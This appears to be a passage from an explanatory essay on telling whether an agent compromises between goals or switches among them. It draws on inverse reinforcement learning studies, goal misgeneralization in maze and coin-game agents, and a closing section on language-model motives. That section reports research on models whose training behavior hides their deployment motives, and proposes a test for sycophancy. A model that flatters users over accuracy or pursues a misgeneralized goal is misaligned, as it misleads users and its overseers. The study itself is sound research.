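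The test for a trade-off works only if the compromise is worth taking. With the middle door at 0.4, the trade-off agent is indifferent between the left and right doors. If it breaks ties at random, it looks just like an agent that switches.

An agent's circumstances may determine which goal it pursues. For example, it might go left when it rains and right when it is dry. If an observer watched it on ten rainy days, it would appear to have only one goal. An observer who suspects this should vary the circumstances and let the weights depend on them.

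If the agent trades its goals off against each other, the observer predicts from the agent's own combined reward. Otherwise, the observer averages the predictions made from each goal separately. It updates the weights in that average if the agent has a single unknown goal, and keeps them fixed if the agent switches between goals at random.

### One reward function for several people

Observers often have records from many people without knowing which person produced each one. This is like watching a single agent that switches between goals, and observers may be tempted to fit one reward function to all the records.

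Suppose half the visitors to the doors have candidate 1's goal, half have candidate 2's, and β = 10. Together they open the left and right doors 49.1% of the time each, and the middle door 1.8% of the time. A single reward function can reproduce these figures exactly by giving the middle door a reward 0.33 lower than the other two. That function ranks the middle door last, although every visitor ranks it second.

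If the observer requires the reward to be a weighted sum of candidates 1 and 2, the best fit gives both a weight of −1.65. This wrongly implies that the visitors dislike both things, when they came for both.

The fitted reward function seems to fit perfectly until conditions change, such as when someone locks the right door. It then predicts that 3.5% of visitors will open the middle door, but 51% do, as in the earlier locked-door example.

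Babeş-Vroman and colleagues avoid this by sorting the recorded paths into clusters. Their method starts with a random reward function for each cluster and calculates the probability that each path came from each cluster. It then refits each cluster's reward function, weighting each path by that probability, and repeats both steps.

In one test, two experts crossed a small grid with puddles, which one avoided and the other ignored. The method sorted all 12 paths sensibly, and it gave an ambiguous path a 0.3 probability of coming from the expert who avoided puddles. It had room for five clusters and produced two distinct policies and three copies, so an observer who weighted the clusters equally would be counting duplicate candidates.

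In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles. Two styles avoided collisions and two hit every car, so no single coefficient for collisions could suit them all. The learner then saw some driving in one style and had to drive well by that style's standards. It made much better use of the earlier drives when it clustered them than when it fitted one reward function to them all. To decide how the learner should drive, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did average the clusters' reward functions, which is correct for choosing actions when the goal is uncertain.

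*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each demonstration its own reward function and assumes that these functions come from a shared population, which the method also infers. As the number of tasks grew, the method improved relative to the best possible policy, while a model that assumed one common reward function slowly got worse.

Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, infer the number of clusters from the data. A path joins an existing cluster with a prior probability proportional to the cluster's size, and always has some chance of starting a new one. They tested this on three drives from each of three simulated highway drivers. Two liked high speed and avoided collisions but preferred opposite lanes, and the third drove slowly and liked to collide.

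| Method | Average lost reward | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim's method | 0.35 | 3.3 |
| A separate reward function for every drive | 0.52 | not applicable |
| Babeş-Vroman's method, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Babeş-Vroman's method, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 2.2 |

The last row shows that merging people with different goals can greatly increase the loss. With a limit of three clusters, the older method often grouped different drivers together, and its loss was nearly nine times that of treating every drive separately. Choi and Kim attribute this to the algorithm getting stuck on poor solutions. They didn't test one reward function fitted to all nine drives, so the loss from complete pooling is unknown here.

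Their experiment with the video game *Mario Bros* includes a player who really does pursue two goals. Four people with different styles played three games each. These are the inferred coefficients for two of the eight features, using the larger of the two clusters that the method found for the enemy killer:

| Player | Killing an enemy | Collecting a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, who does both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
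| Coin collector | −0.81 | 1.00 |
| Enemy killer | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Speedy player, who avoids both | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mean of the four | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The mean describes a player who hardly cares about enemies or coins, and nobody played like that. Averaging the coin collector and the enemy killer doesn't produce the expert either. Their average is 0.10 for enemies and 0 for coins, because each dislikes what the other wants. So an observer who knows that an agent combines two goals still can't assume that its reward function is the average of two single-goal candidates.

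### Trained agents with coins and cheese

The earlier hypothetical example of a coin at the end of a level comes from a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play a game in which reaching a coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

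The earlier averaged reward put the probability of this agent's behavior at zero, while the mixed prediction put it at one in three. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it did so all 114 times it got there, so its goal was closer to "move right" than to "coin" or "end of the level".

The network also had a critic, which estimated future reward during training. Its estimates were highest at positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So even a reward estimate from inside the agent would have predicted the wrong behavior, because the part that chose the actions had learned something else.

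Other experiments suggest that an agent can pursue more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. They describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

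In one experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The other 11% could be mistakes, or they could be mazes where the line was closer and the agent weighed distance against color. We can't tell which from the percentage alone. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes with objects in three colors and four shapes, and a design like this would let researchers vary color, shape and distance separately.

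Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They compare the probability of its path under a mixture of reward-seeking agents with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. The first mixture averages the agents' predicted paths without adding their rewards together. In their grid example, each candidate agent tries to reach one particular square, so the mixture does not include an agent that trades one square off against another.

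### Does the maze agent switch or compromise?

The best-studied of these agents is a simulated mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese could later be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran this network in about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it wasn't reliably pursuing the cheese alone or the corner alone. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, so its choice wasn't random. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different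 contexts.

A fixed trade-off could look the same, though. Suppose the cheese is worth c, the corner is worth k, and the mouse discounts later rewards by γ per step. If the cheese is m steps away and the corner n, the mouse prefers the cheese when

cγᵐ > kγⁿ

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and the cheese worth twice as much as the corner, the mouse heads for the cheese unless it is at least 7 steps farther away than the corner. The mouse's reward function stays the same throughout, though someone who looked only at where the mouse ended up would think it switches goals.

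The regressions offer a way to test this, and they have the same difficulty as the ecologists' models, because the distances are strongly correlated. Peli Grietzer describes the analysis at more length in a forum post. Six distances predicted the mouse's choice when he used them one at a time. All six had negative coefficients, meaning that a greater distance went with less cheese. With all six in one model, some of the signs changed:

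| Distance | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all six |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | Negative | −2.522 |
| Cheese to corner square, steps | Negative | 1.142 |
| Cheese to corner region, straight line | Negative | 0.282 |
| Cheese to corner region, steps | Negative | −0.003 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | Negative | −1.200 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | Negative | −0.523 |

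The paper prints the last coefficient as +0.523 but says its sign didn't change, so the forum post probably has the correct figure. The accounts also differ on sign changes across 200 random subsets of the distances. The paper reports none for the three distances it relies on, while Grietzer reports "a few sign flips" for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

Mini and colleagues take a changed sign as evidence that a distance has no meaningful influence. For the number of steps from the cheese to the corner, there is a better explanation. The mazes have no loops, so the only route between the two runs through the decision square:

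steps from cheese to corner = steps from decision square to cheese + steps from decision square to corner

When a model holds the steps to the cheese fixed, extra steps between the cheese and the corner must therefore be extra steps to the corner. A mouse that cares about both should choose the cheese more often when the corner is farther away, which matches the positive coefficient. Another of Grietzer's regressions fits this reading. When he added the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region, its coefficient was 1.24, and the coefficient for steps from cheese to corner fell from 1.10 to 0.04. The sign depends on which other variables the model holds fixed, as it did with the sage-grouse habitats.

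The mouse responds to the number of steps roughly as a trade-off agent would. But the effect of straight-line distance is evidence against a simple trade-off, because that distance shouldn't matter to a mouse that has to walk around the walls.

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese adds little to the three-distance model's predictions. Leaving it out lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also checked 13 networks trained with corner regions of different sizes, and the coefficient for this distance was zero in three of them and positive in one.

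The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is much stronger evidence. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, and its coefficient was negative in all 13 networks. A mouse with fixed rewards for the cheese and the corner has no obvious reason to like cheese better when it is near the corner.

Grietzer thinks this favors a description in which separate parts of the network push for different plans, with strengths that depend on context. But he also suggests a fixed reward function that might explain the main effects. The mouse would get some reward on every step for being near the corner, plus a constant amount for being on the cheese, and wouldn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. He is skeptical of such models but says they deserve a fair test. An observer should therefore consider both context-dependent switching and a fixed reward function with a richer trade-off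 as possible explanations.

The agent may also have goals that nobody has listed. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The group's original forum post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, says that the agent's goals are richer than any combination of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner.

Examining the network's internal activity provides evidence that observing its behavior alone can't. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer, that track the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, and the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. The action changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting a single value in one channel was often enough to draw the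 mouse towards a chosen spot. These results support a separate cheese-seeking mechanism, but they don't show how the network combines it with whatever draws the mouse to the corner.

A later student project, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, suggests that the failures may come from particular channels that don't work reliably in unfamiliar mazes. If so, the agent could sometimes go to the corner because it processes the maze incorrectly, not because reaching the corner is one of its goals.

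### Mixed motives in language models

Researchers now ask the same question about language models, whose training rewards many kinds of behavior at once. *The behavioral selection model*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, starts from the principle that training tends to strengthen whatever motives lead to rewarded behavior. Those motives can be a single goal or a mix of several. The post describes itself as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas, so it offers an argument about what to expect rather than a measurement of what models want.

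A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that identical behavior in training can lead to radically different behavior in deployment, depending on the motive behind it, as in the example of the lever and the doors. It also concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. An observer who assumes that the candidates stay fixed also leaves this out.

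*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most research on the character of language models only catalogs what they do across a fixed range of prompts. Such a catalog can't distinguish between motives that predict the same answers to those prompts. The post calls for evidence from inside the models and for interventions that make rival motives predict different behavior.

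The three-door tests suggest a form for such an intervention. Suppose a model often agrees with users who are wrong. Its goal might be approval alone, a weighted mix of approval and accuracy, or approval on some topics and accuracy on others. A researcher could have it choose among a flattering reply, a blunt correction, and a tactful correction that is nearly as accurate as the blunt one and more welcome. A model that weighs both goals should often pick the tactful reply, while one that switches between them should pick the flattering reply on some topics and the blunt one on others. Repeating the test within each topic would show whether the choice depends on the topic or on chance.
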